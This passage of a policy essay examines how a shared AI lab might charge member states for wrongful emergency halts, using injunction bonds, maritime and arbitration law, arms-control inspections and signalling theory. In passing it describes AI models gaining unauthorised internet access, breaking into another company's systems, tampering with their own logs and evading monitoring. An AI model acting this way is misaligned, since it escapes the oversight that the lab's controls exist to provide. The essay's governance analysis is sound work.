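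Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that a court could grant an order to anyone with some sort of claim who could cover the defendant's whole loss. The judge would not need to predict who would win, because the applicant would be risking its own money on that prediction. In practice, though, courts still examine the merits and ask whether the harm is irreparable, partly because money doesn't repair every wrong and partly because a rich applicant could otherwise buy the order. A shared lab with kill switches might have no such screening at the start, so it would have to rely more on the charge to discourage unjustified halts.

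The argument works best when the applicant receives most of the benefit of the order, as a patent owner does. A member that halts a dangerous training run receives only a small part of the benefit, since the other members and everyone else are safer too. Full liability would make that member pay the whole cost of a mistaken halt, even though it receives only a fraction of the benefit of a correct one.

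Suppose a halt costs the lab USD 660 million, the chance that the danger is real is 10 percent, and a halt would then save the members USD 20 billion. The expected saving is USD 2 billion, so the members as a group should want the halt. A member with a 2 percent share of both costs and savings expects to save USD 40 million. If the review body always rules correctly, under full liability that member expects to pay about USD 595 million, so it won't halt the lab. If the members share the loss by stake, it pays about USD 13 million whatever the verdict, and the halt is worthwhile.

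If the bond counts toward the lab's loss, the member would still halt if the bond was below about USD 30 million, or less than 5 percent of the cost. But a bond that small may not stop a member from halting on a pretext. A member that expected its own companies to gain USD 100 million from the delay could forfeit USD 30 million, pay its share of the remaining loss and still gain overall.

One possible answer is to charge the applicant for what it gained. *Remedies for Wrongfully-issued Preliminary Injunctions* describes current law as imposing only partial liability on applicants, with restitution rarely available, and argues for taking away their profits from a wrongful order. Under this rule, a sincere member would pay little or nothing, because it had no profit to give up, while the member in the example would lose its USD 100 million. The review body would not have to judge anyone's motives,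 but it would have to estimate what the member's companies had gained from a month's delay. A government might also gain something that doesn't appear in any company's accounts, such as a concession in trade talks.

### Setting the amount

The main objection to bonds is that judges must set them before anyone knows how long the order will last or what it will cost. When Apotex began selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix in 2006, a court stopped further sales. According to Crouch, Apotex asked for USD 4 billion in security and the court set it at USD 400 million. Hetero, which was trying to sell a generic version of Nuedexta, got no security. Plavix was a far bigger product, which explains some of the difference, but the order against Hetero still blocked commercial sales.

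The range across all types of case is much wider.

| Case | What the dispute concerned | Security |
|---|---|---:|
| Sanofi v. Apotex | Sales of a generic blood thinner | USD 400 million |
| Boynes v. Limetree | A refinery's free water program | USD 50,000 |
| Habitat v. Forest Service | Winter logging | USD 10,000 |
| Langmi | Sales on Amazon | USD 10,000 |
| Bragg v. Robertson | Mining permits | USD 5,000 |
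| Abdullah v. County of St. Louis | Constitutional rights | USD 100 |
| Otsuka v. Hetero | Sales of a generic drug | None until the appeal |

Some of these differences are deliberate, since courts lower the amount for people who cannot pay. Others come from confused reasoning. Robinson points out that judges sometimes deny a bond because they think the applicant is likely to win and the defendant therefore has nothing to lose. But an applicant usually has to be likely to win to get an injunction, so on this reasoning almost nobody would provide security. These judges overlook the bond's purpose, which is to cover the cases where the forecast is wrong. If the applicant has a 70 percent chance of winning and a wrongful order would cost the defendant 100 units, the defendant still has a 30 percent chance of needing the full 100.

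A shared lab could avoid some of this guesswork. Judges deal with a different business in nearly every case, while a review body would deal with the same lab each time and could set a daily charge from the lab's computing records. The members could agree on the formula before any of them wanted a halt. Similar halts would then cost similar amounts, though a daily charge based on idle chips might not measure the right loss.

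### Governments as applicants and defendants

Rule 65(c) exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies from giving security. English courts also usually excuse a public authority that is enforcing the law. Such an authority has a duty to act and doesn't profit from the order, and it might leave serious wrongdoing alone if it had to risk public money each time. A business that the government wrongly stopped may therefore never recover its loss.

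The federal exemption does not mention US states. In ELR's *Alabama ex rel. Siegelman v. EPA*, Alabama had given a bond for an injunction that an appeals court later found wrongful. The court applied the ordinary presumption that the winning defendants should recover, and it found the trial judge's reasons for deciding otherwise insufficient. Alabama is not sovereign in the way a member of a shared lab would be, but the case is an example of a government that had to answer for its bond in a dispute with a higher authority.

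In March 2025, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, which directs federal agencies to demand security from people who seek injunctions against the government. Agencies must request an amount equal to the government's potential costs and damages, based on a "reasoned assessment" of the harm, unless extraordinary circumstances justify an exception. If the applicant does not comply, agencies must argue that the court should refuse or dissolve the injunction. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the policy as a way to cover losses from wrongly issued orders.

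The memorandum's stated aim is to stop activist groups from bringing meritless suits at the taxpayer's expense. US Senator Chuck Grassley made a similar case to the Attorney General, arguing that injunctions against the executive can cost taxpayers billions of dollars and that courts were ignoring the plain text of the rule. Both are right that the rule contains no general exemption for people who sue the government. But plaintiffs could hardly ever provide security on that scale, so demanding the full amount would protect even unlawful government policies from interim orders. The federal government would also be demanding security that it is never required to give.

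Robinson objects that large bonds would make protection from unlawful government action "a privilege available primarily to well-resourced litigants". She proposes a nominal bond in most cases. Where a larger sum is justified, she would ask the plaintiffs to pay only their proportional share of the government's cost, because the government can spread the rest across all taxpayers. She would also subtract the money the government saves by delaying a policy. Dividing the loss from a halt among states according to their stakes in the lab rests on much the same idea as her proportional shares.

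Courts were already waiving bonds in suits against the second Trump administration before the memorandum. Robinson describes a challenge to limits on funding for gender-affirming care in which the judge required no bond because the plaintiffs were likely to win. In a case about the suspension of refugee programs, the court refused the government's request for a bond in a single sentence. Two courts that blocked the order on birthright citizenship also waived bonds, and a judge who blocked orders against diversity programs set "a nominal bond of zero dollars". These rulings came in the administration's first weeks, so they show the practice the memorandum was meant to change, not how judges responded to it.

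The memorandum has limited legal effect because it tells agencies what to request, while Rule 65(c) leaves the proper amount to the judge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. CASA that district courts generally could not issue injunctions protecting people beyond the parties to a case. Robinson concludes that the administration no longer needed bonds to restrain such orders. The Otsuka decision a year later helped the government by stressing how seriously courts in one region take the bond requirement, but it also repeated the exceptions for noncommercial cases and important federal rights. Plaintiffs who challenge government policies can still rely on both exceptions.

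### Poor and public-interest applicants

Courts disagree about whether acting for the public good should excuse an applicant from posting a full bond. ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Grant* (1972) reports that the Fourth Circuit saw little reason to require more than a nominal bond from environmental groups that wanted to stop work on a stream channel and had no financial stake in the result.

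The Seventh Circuit took a stricter view in a case about logging. Habitat Education Center, a nonprofit, won an injunction in January 2009 that barred the US Forest Service from logging part of a national forest in Wisconsin that winter. Habitat deposited USD 10,000 with the court. The judge later dissolved the injunction and dismissed the suit, according to Courthouse News. Habitat then argued that a nonprofit devoted to the environment should not have had to provide a bond. The appeals court rejected that argument in an opinion by Richard Posner, who also wrote Coyne-Delany, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2010).

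Habitat's exposure was still modest. *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service* explains that if the injunction had stood, the group's only cost would have been losing the use of its USD 10,000 while the court held it. Because the injunction did not stand, Habitat could also owe damages, but no more than the deposit. A public-interest applicant may be able to accept that kind of risk if the court keeps the deposit low.

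Inability to pay is a stronger excuse. In 2021, an oil refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, sprayed oily mist over nearby homes and contaminated residents' drinking water tanks. The owner agreed to provide free bottled water to about 20,000 people. When that program ended, residents asked the court to make the company continue it. The judge ordered water for those who could not afford it without giving up other necessities, and set security at USD 50,000. The company objected that this was far below the cost of the water.

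The Third Circuit upheld the lower amount in 2024. According to *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation*, the court said the bond was meant to compensate a wrongfully restrained defendant and to make the applicant "think carefully" before it asks for an order. A judge may set a smaller amount only after finding that the applicant cannot provide the full one, and must weigh the applicant's means against the hardships on both sides. USD 50,000 could not repay the company, but it was a large enough sum for the residents to give them reason to be careful.

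The article also argues that a small bond is fair because the applicant has passed the four-part test for an injunction. By then, a judge has found that the applicant will probably win and would otherwise suffer serious harm, so a wrongful order is unlikely. This argument would not apply to a halt that a single member orders without prior review. The lab would need an early review, perhaps within days, before the halting member could claim a small bond on the same grounds.

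### Is a halting state more like a company or a regulator?

A member state of a shared AI lab has some of the interests of a private applicant. It owns part of the lab, its companies may compete with the lab's other backers, and it could gain from a delay. It also chooses when to act and has no neutral official above it. A court that treated the state like a drug company would require security and make the state pay for mistakes made in good faith.

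In other respects, the member resembles a public authority. A government that stops a dangerous model protects people far beyond its own borders and may gain nothing except safety. The argument that liability makes officials timid is especially strong here, because missing a danger could be much worse than leaving chips idle for a month. On this view, the lab should treat the halt as law enforcement and not require the member to post security.

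The second comparison is weak because a regulator enforces rules against people subject to its authority, while a member of a shared lab has no authority over the other members. The members are partners that disagree about whether the work is safe, and each could claim to be acting for the public. If the lab had its own safety office with a duty to stop dangerous work, that office would be closer to a regulator and have a better claim to the exemption.

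A general exemption for governments would also defeat the bond requirement, because every potential applicant in the lab is a government. A narrower exemption copied from Rule 65(c) would be worse, because it would excuse the United States, the dominant member in Forethought's plan, but still require security from its smaller partners.

A state that halts the lab is probably most like an applicant that acts partly for the public and partly for itself, such as the St. Croix residents. They wanted clean water for their own families, but the judge also saw a benefit to the wider community. The court made them guarantee only part of the company's loss. The equivalent for a state would be a limited bond that reflects its means, with a higher charge if the review body found bad faith. This would suit a member state with little to gain from delay better than one whose own companies were close behind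 the lab.

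## When a halt counts as wrong

A member that posts a bond needs to know what will make it lose the money. A halt could count as wrong if the danger turned out not to exist, if the member had too little reason to fear it, or if the member used its right to halt for some other purpose. Existing law contains a model for each test.

A halt is unfounded if the danger that prompted it turns out not to have existed. It is unreasonable if the member should not have ordered it in the circumstances, and abusive if the member misused its right to order it. One halt can be all three. The hardest case is a halt that is unfounded but reasonable, where a careful member acted on good evidence of a danger that did not exist.

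### Unfounded suspicions at sea

A warship normally has no right to stop another country's merchant ship on the high seas, the waters outside national control. Article 110 of *High Seas*, a part of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), allows a warship to board a foreign ship if there is "reasonable ground for suspecting" piracy, slave trading or one of three other problems, such as having no nationality. The warship can send an officer by boat to check the ship's papers, and the boarding party may search further if suspicion remains.

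If the suspicions "prove to be unfounded", the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage, without proof that the warship behaved badly. A boarding requires reasonable grounds, but a navy that had them and followed every step correctly can still owe money. The article does not specify who decides the claim or who pays, though the payer is presumably the warship's government.

The ship loses its claim if its own acts justified the suspicions. A similar exception could apply to a shared lab. If its managers withheld test results, or a model in training tampered with its own logs, the lab would have caused the alarm and should not be able to bill the member that halted it. The exception would also give managers a reason to keep good records and share them.

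Strict compensation is easier to accept at sea than in a lab. A search will usually show whether a ship is carrying slaves, and a ship that loses a few hours loses little money. For some more serious kinds of interference, the convention is more lenient towards the state that interferes. A state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy is liable under Article 106 only if it acted "without adequate grounds". Under Article 111, a ship stopped outside the territorial sea after a chase by a coastal state can claim compensation only if the circumstances did not justify the chase. A government with good but mistaken evidence would therefore probably owe compensation for a brief boarding but not for a seizure. The convention does not explain the difference, but a month-long halt at USD 22 million a day is more like a seizure than a brief boarding.

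The two-step boarding procedure may be a more useful model for a lab than the compensation rule. A member could first demand the lab's test records, then order a one-day pause if it still had concerns after reading them. Strict compensation for that day would be a thirtieth of the bill for a month-long halt.

### Unreasonable orders in arbitration

In commercial arbitration, companies take a dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court, and the tribunal can order interim measures, which work much like preliminary injunctions. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, includes a liability rule for these measures in Article 17G of its Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration (2006). The party that requested a measure is liable for the resulting costs and damages if the tribunal later determines that, in the circumstances, the measure "should not have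 been granted". The tribunal may award the money at any point in the proceedings. A model law has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, as Hong Kong did with Article 17G in the *Hong Kong Arbitration Ordinance*.

According to UNCITRAL's *Settlement of commercial disputes* (2004), delegates first agreed on a tougher rule in October 2002, under which applicants would have to give security and would be strictly liable for the harm from an unjustified measure. A year later they were unsure whether "unjustified" referred to the measure itself or to the outcome of the whole case, as in Austria, where an applicant is strictly liable if its claim later fails. They felt strongly that the final decision should not be essential to determining whether a measure was justified.

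They also discussed orders that a tribunal makes without hearing the other side. Some thought strict liability suited only these orders, because they carry more risk of error. They considered making the applicant liable for requesting such an order even if it proved justified, but the prevailing view was against this. The same concern about error applies to a member with a kill switch, who stops the lab before anyone has heard the other members. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for a halt than for an ordinary interim measure, unless the treaty provides for a hearing soon after the halt.

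The present test dates from February 2004. UNCITRAL reported one objection that the test might not allow damages where a measure rested on incorrect facts. An alternative draft would have let the tribunal award whatever it considered appropriate in all the circumstances, but it received little support. Delegates who preferred the present wording said it gave tribunals more guidance.

At a later session, somebody pointed out that the draft did not seem to make the applicant liable if a measure met every requirement when the tribunal granted it but later turned out to be unjustified. According to UNCITRAL, delegates considered asking instead whether the measure "was unjustified". Opponents replied that this would invite arguments about whether the tribunal had been right to grant the measure, and might make the tribunal liable. The group did not adopt the change.

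A reasonable but unfounded halt would fall into this gap. Article 17G seems to excuse it, although "in the circumstances" might include facts that came to light later. A lab treaty could remove the doubt by telling the review body to consider only what the member knew, or could easily have found out, on the day of the halt. Good intentions would not excuse a government that panicked over a rumor, because its halt would still be unreasonable. Delegates also had before them a more forgiving Swiss rule, under which an applicant that proves its good faith may owe less or nothing.

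A review body would at first have less reason than a tribunal to worry about its own responsibility, because the member orders the halt. It would have more reason if it reviewed the evidence early and let the halt continue. Suppose it did so on the fifth day, then rejected the halt on the thirtieth. If the member had to pay for the whole month, it would be paying for 25 days that the body had approved. If the treaty made the member pay only for the first five days, its bill would fall from USD 660 million to USD 110 million, and the members would share the rest.

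### Abusive requests for inspection

Arms-control treaties have the most lenient test. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The convention's Executive Council, a group of member states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention" and three-quarters of all its members vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote.

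If the Council is divided or slow, the inspection goes ahead. If a lab with nine founders copied this rule, it would need seven votes to stop a halt. The halting member could not vote, so any two of the other eight could keep the halt going.

After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether that state "should bear any of the financial implications" of the inspection. An abusive state may therefore pay nothing, and a state that made an honest mistake does not have to pay under this clause.

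Under Article IX, states must also refrain from "unfounded" requests, but the word probably means something different there than in the law of the sea. The same paragraph requires a state to supply the information behind its concern, which suggests that a request is unfounded if it has no basis, not if nothing is found. If a lab treaty used the word without defining it, a member might not know whether its concern had to prove correct or only had to be supported by evidence.

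The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, has a more detailed list of sanctions. Its Executive Council must approve an inspection before it starts. *Article IV*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary that includes the US view of the treaty, says the Council can refuse or end an inspection because the request is frivolous or abusive. The Council must then decide whether to make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the Council. It can impose these measures without the approval of the full membership. If the Council finds abuse only after an inspection is complete, it normally makes recommendations to the full membership instead. The treaty has not entered into force, so no state has yet faced these sanctions.

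The money at stake is also modest. Under the test-ban treaty, an abusive state may have to pay for the inspectorate's preparations, but the treaty does not mention losses at the inspected site. The chemical weapons treaty's phrase "financial implications" is vaguer, but it also refers to the inspection and does not obviously cover a factory's lost production. A lab treaty that charged an abusive member for a month of idle chips would go well beyond either precedent.

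The word "frivolous" could make the abuse test easier to apply, because a review body can often decide from the file alone that a halt had no serious evidence behind it. To find that a halt was abusive, the body would have to judge the member's purpose, but it might not need an admission. It could check, for example, whether the member let its own companies continue the same kind of work, or refused to look at test results that might have reassured it.

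A shared lab could not easily copy the Council. Most states on an arms-control council have no direct stake in a particular inspection, so excluding the two sides still leaves plenty of neutral voters. In a shared lab, every other member bears part of the loss from a halt, so the members would be voting on whether to collect money for themselves. That is a good reason to give the decision to an independent panel.

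| Standard | What the review body must decide | Who decides in the legal model | Who pays for a reasonable halt that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfounded | Was the danger real? | Article 110 names nobody | The halting member |
| Unreasonable | Should the member have ordered the halt in the circumstances? | The arbitral tribunal | All members, by stake |
| Abusive | Did the member misuse its right? | The treaty's Executive Council | All members, by stake |

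### Nineteen halts out of twenty

Suppose a halt costs the lab 10 units and has a 5 percent chance of averting a harm of 1,000. The expected benefit is 50, so the members as a group should want the halt. A member that ordered 20 such halts would cost the lab 200 units and save it 1,000 on average. But it would also lose, on average, 19 of the 20 cases under the unfounded standard, because those halts averted no harm.

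If a halt costs 10 and has a 95 percent chance of being unfounded, a treaty that makes the halting member pay in full for unfounded halts gives that member an expected charge of 9.5. A member with a 2 percent stake that receives 2 percent of the benefit expects to gain only 1, so it does not call a halt. If the members share the cost of reasonable halts in proportion to their stakes, it pays 0.2 and has a reason to act.

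The group benefits from a halt whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. If costs follow stakes, a member with a 2 percent stake would halt at the same threshold, because its share of the costs equals its share of the benefits. Under the unfounded standard, it would wait until the chance of danger reached about 34 percent. A member with a larger stake would risk the charge at a lower chance of danger.

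| Member's stake | Expected net gain if it pays for unfounded halts | Expected net gain if members share the loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2% | −8.5 | 0.8 |
| 15% | −2.1 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| 52% | 16.2 | 20.8 |

A member would need a stake of about 19 percent to order this halt under the unfounded standard. In Forethought's plan, only the United States has a stake that large, and it could already order a halt by majority vote. The small founders, which need the kill switch most, could not afford to use it. A country that counted its own people's safety as well as its investment might expect a larger benefit, but it would still need about 19 percent of the total benefit.

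The other two standards protect a small member only if the review body applies them accurately. Suppose the body sometimes mistakes a reasonable halt for an unreasonable one and charges the member the full 10 units. A member with a 2 percent stake breaks even if this happens about 8 percent of the time. If it expects a higher error rate, it will not call a halt, even under the more lenient standard. Mistaken findings of abuse would have the same effect.

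A smaller charge leaves more room for error by the review body. With a bond of 2 units that counts toward the lab's loss, the member would still order the halt if the review body wrongly rejected up to about 41 percent of reasonable halts. Under the unfounded standard, the member would not order the halt with the same bond, because it would lose the bond 95 percent of the time. The bond would have to be less than about 9 percent of the cost of the halt for the member to act under that standard.

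A run of failed halts is also weak evidence of abuse. A member that orders 20 sensible halts of this kind has a 36 percent chance of never finding a danger. If a dishonest member's halts coincided with a real danger 1 percent of the time, ten failures in a row would be only about one and a half times as likely from that member as from the sincere one.

### Proof after a repair

A search of a ship usually shows whether the suspicion was correct, but a review of a halt may not, because the lab will have used the time to fix whatever worried the member. Suppose a member stops a training run because the model seems able to evade the lab's monitoring. Engineers improve the monitoring, go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the training. When the run resumes, the model behaves well. The review body then sees a safe model and cannot observe what the original run would have done, so a successful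 repair can make the halt look unnecessary.

The lab could preserve some of the evidence by saving an untouched copy of the model on the first day of the halt. The review body could then test the copy in a secure facility. This would work best for a danger already present in the model, though testers could still miss it. If the danger would have appeared only after another month of training, the direct way to check would be to continue the run the member wanted to stop.

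The burden of proof would therefore greatly affect how many halts a member pays for. Suppose 5 halts out of 100 concern a real danger. Tests confirm the danger in 3 of them, show that 40 other halts were needless, and leave 57 unresolved. The member pays for 97 halts if it must prove the danger, but only 40 if the lab must prove there was none.

The phrase "prove to be unfounded" seems to fit the second arrangement better, since an unresolved suspicion has not been proved unfounded. The MAGIC proposal likewise puts the burden on those who want to continue. But even a 40 percent chance of paying the full cost is far above the 8 percent that a member with a 2 percent stake could tolerate.

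A test of reasonableness avoids part of this problem because it depends on evidence that existed before the repair. Article 115 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is a small parallel. It requires states to ensure that a shipowner who sacrifices an anchor or net to avoid damaging an undersea cable can recover the loss from the cable's owner. The shipowner must prove the sacrifice and must have taken all reasonable precautions beforehand, but does not have to prove that the cable would otherwise have broken. The payment also goes in the opposite direction from a forfeited bond, because the party that benefited from the precaution pays the party that took it.

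Even so, reviewers who know that a danger never appeared may find it hard to judge how likely it once seemed. The treaty could require them to see only the file from the day of the halt and to record an estimate before learning the later results. In the arithmetic example, they would have to decide whether the chance of danger was above 1 percent and also estimate the possible harm. If the harm was 100 units instead of 1,000, the chance would have to be above 10 percent, and a halt based on a 5 percent chance would no longer be worthwhile.

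Members would not have equal access to the evidence. The test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem with national technical means, such as a country's own satellites and sensors. According to the commentary in *Article IV*, some states opposed inspection requests based on these means because they feared that the countries with the best equipment would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on allowing such requests, and the treaty lets states base a request on national means, the shared monitoring network, or both.

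Members with their own AI experts could more easily show that a halt was reasonable. A small founding state would depend on the lab's records and on outside specialists. If it cannot see the records before it halts the lab, it may look careless even when its suspicion is correct. Its right to see them could matter as much as the wording of the standard.

### The 2026 pauses as test cases

The 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic pauses are useful test cases if we imagine that a single member of a shared lab ordered them.

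OpenAI paused in September after a research model gained limited internet access. If a member state had halted a shared lab over such an incident, citing a weakness in the lab's controls, its suspicion would have been correct. If it had warned that the model was about to escape for good, a review body might well have called the halt unfounded. A member that faced a charge for unfounded halts would therefore have reason to describe the danger as vaguely as possible, so the treaty would have to require a specific statement when the halt began. The description would matter less under the reasonableness standard, since the model had already gained access it was not supposed to have.

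During that pause, OpenAI's testing agents found previously unknown flaws. A member whose halt uncovers a different problem from the one it feared would want the discovery to justify the halt. But a determined search would probably find flaws in any large computer system, so if every discovery counted, almost no halt would be unfounded. A review body that judged the halt by the evidence available beforehand would disregard whether it happened to uncover a flaw.

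Anthropic's freeze in April shows another problem with the unfounded standard. The company flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments as faulty, and the teams responsible tested and repaired them. The faults were real, but they do not prove that training in those environments would have produced a dangerous model. Most of the environments were sound, and a strict reviewer might call the freeze on those unfounded and charge the member for that share of the delay. This would be unfair if nobody could have identified the faulty ones without stopping to check. The reasonableness standard would allow a freeze on all the environments for as long as the check took.

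The July pause is easier to justify at the start, because models had already broken into another company's systems. Any of the three standards should excuse a member that stopped the work then. But the largest planned training run remained on hold for more than five weeks, and a halt that is reasonable on the first day may become unreasonable once the lab has fixed the problem. A member that ordered a halt for honest reasons could also prolong it for dishonest ones. The review body would need to apply the standard to both the original order and the length of the halt.

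The test-ban treaty lets its Council stop an inspection that goes on too long. According to the treaty text from the CTBTO, the organization responsible for the treaty, inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it within 72 hours of receiving the report. The inspectors can also recommend an early end, which takes effect unless two thirds of the Council rejects it within 72 hours.

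A shared lab would need faster checks, since 25 days of idle chips would cost USD 550 million in the earlier example. It might also reverse the default after a week or two, so that the halt ended unless the review body extended it. This would protect the lab against an endless halt, but would be dangerous if the body could not finish its tests in time. A short extension for unresolved cases would reduce that risk.

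### Why states may hesitate to use a right

A clause that charges only for abuse might still discourage honest states, because they cannot be sure that a council will believe them. This effect would be hard to measure from the number of challenge inspections alone. Even if states never requested one, the charge might not be the reason, because the chemical weapons treaty gives them several other reasons to hold back.

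The most obvious reason is that Article IX offers milder ways to raise a concern. A state can ask another for an explanation, which is due within 10 days, or send the question through the Executive Council. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts, and the state may request a special session. Under the treaty, states should first try to resolve doubts by consultation "whenever possible". States that get satisfactory answers this way do not need an inspection.

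An inspection could also be politically and militarily damaging. The requesting state has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a secret surveillance method. The inspected state can protect sensitive installations that have nothing to do with the treaty, so inspectors may come away without a clear answer. The final report goes to every member. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, even if it moved the evidence in time. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. Some states may obey the treaty because they know an inspection is possible, in which case a lack of requests would be a sign of success.

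The charge seems minor compared with these reasons. A state pays only after a finding of abuse, and probably only part of the inspection's cost. That could matter to a very poor government, but it is very unlikely to stop a rich one from pursuing a serious suspicion about chemical weapons. Blaming the charge for a lack of inspections would require evidence that states still used the free routes. If they avoided those too, fear of exposure or retaliation would be a better explanation.

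The same caution would apply to a shared lab, although the sums would be much larger. If members never halted it, the charge might be too high, but they might also fear angering the United States or revealing what they knew about a model. The treaty could let members ask the lab, at no charge, for an explanation within a day or two, before any halt. If small members often asked but never ordered a halt, even after poor answers, the charge would be a plausible reason. If they never asked either, a smaller charge would probably change little.

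## What paying for a halt can signal

The charge for a rejected halt may also affect how the other members react when a halt begins. The member that ordered it may know something they don't, perhaps from an intelligence report or its own experts' tests, and they have to decide quickly how seriously to take it. If that member has put its own money at risk, the others have some reason to think it is really worried.

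A kill switch stops the lab whether or not anyone believes the member that used it. But if the other members think the warning is honest, they are more likely to help test the model and less likely to retaliate in other negotiations. The payment is useful as evidence of honesty mainly in the first days, because the review body's verdict will eventually be better evidence.

### Warnings that cost nothing

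Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. It works well between people who want the same thing. A climber has no reason to lie to a partner about a fraying rope that holds them both. Members of a shared AI lab all want to avoid a disaster, but a member whose companies are a few months behind would also like a delay, and would give the same warning as a member that was really afraid. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, describes this as the basic problem of credibility in international politics. Other members will give a warning less weight if they know the sender has a reason to bluff.

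Messages that cost nothing to send can still influence people. In games that Quek ran for an earlier study, 51 percent of online players and 56 percent of players at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology backed down after a threat that had cost the other player nothing. A member that could not afford a bond might still persuade some of the others.

A message can be more believable if sending it costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one. The economist Michael Spence showed this for the job market in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, so they look at education. Spence assumed that education does not make anyone more productive, but it can still reveal ability if able people find it easier to get. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by 60 units, and the effort costs an able student 40 and a less able one 100. Only the able student will take the degree,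 so employers can treat it as a sign of ability. If it cost both students 40, both would take it and employers would learn nothing about their ability.

A member's ordinary share of the idle-compute cost is more like the degree that costs everyone 40. In the 30-day example, a member with a 2 percent stake pays about USD 13 million whether its fear is real or feigned. The payment rules out halts worth less than that to the member but does little to separate honest members from dishonest ones.

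Quek describes a second mechanism from Spence's work, the "contingent contract", in which the terms depend on something the buyer will find out later. With a warranty, for example, a dealer who knows a car is sound can offer free repairs at little expected cost, while the same offer would be expensive for a dealer who knows the engine is failing. A bond works like a warranty on a warning. A sincere member expects to get its deposit back more often than one using the warning as a pretext, so the same deposit costs the sincere member less on average.

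### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, adapted these ideas to diplomacy and war. He distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs, such as by paying to mobilize troops, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they back down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

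Quek adds two more kinds of signal, based on when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for a halt.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Depends on later events? | Example from security policy | Nearest equivalent for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Money spent on mobilizing troops | A fee that nobody refunds |
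| Installment | Later | No | Upkeep of a nuclear base abroad | The member's share of the loss for each idle day |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public threat that is embarrassing to drop | An undertaking in damages |
| Reducible | At once, with a possible refund | Yes | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | A bond |

Quek finds examples of reducible costs in the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy evacuated the families of US personnel at Guantanamo Bay, which was disruptive at the time but would have saved lives in a war. Soviet intelligence also reported an order to prepare US hospitals for casualties. This was one of the key reports Khrushchev received just before deciding to propose a settlement.

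A bond fits Quek's category imperfectly. A state that builds shelters can recover some of their value by carrying out its own threat, whereas a member that halts a lab has already acted and gets its bond back only if a panel agrees with it. The bond is therefore a better signal of how the member expects the review to go than of how determined the member is.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from some territory. Each person saw one kind, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

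| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could get the money back. With the other three kinds of cost, low-cost threats scored slightly below costless ones, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This mildly supports small bonds, since a modest refundable deposit might impress the other members more than a modest fee.

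The result is less solid than it looks. When the cost was zero, the four groups faced economically the same situation, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have shifted ratings by more than the 0.93 points that the low refundable cost added. Respondents were also judging whether X would keep its word. A refund for going to war gives X a direct reason to fight, while a refund for a justified halt cannot make the danger more real.

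Governments may react differently from survey respondents, though Quek cites research in which elite decision-makers responded to costly signals much as the public did. Quek's earlier games gave a more worrying result. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the payment carried information, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without it. The other members of a lab might similarly ignore a bond.

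### Costly signals in AI policy

AI researchers have applied the same four categories to governments and companies. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives examples of each. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Long-term checks on how data centers use their chips are installment costs. One reducible cost is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, which is expensive at first but may pay off later.

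These examples are less definite than a bond, which has a stated amount and a review body that rules on it. It is hard to say how much money a company loses by breaking a promise to test its models, or who would decide that the promise had been broken. CSET also warns that outsiders can misread signals, and suggests testing them in tabletop exercises. Before signing a treaty, prospective members of a lab could rehearse a halt with bonds of different sizes to see whether the amount changed anyone's mind.

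*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think sunk costs would work badly because a state with aggressive plans gains even more from calming its rivals than a peaceful one does. The aggressive state would pay the cost, wait until it had the upper hand and then attack. They consider reducible costs among the more promising options, such as putting assets in escrow that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. However, they doubt that any practical sum could outweigh the gains from overwhelming power, and they note that governments have little experience with such arrangements.

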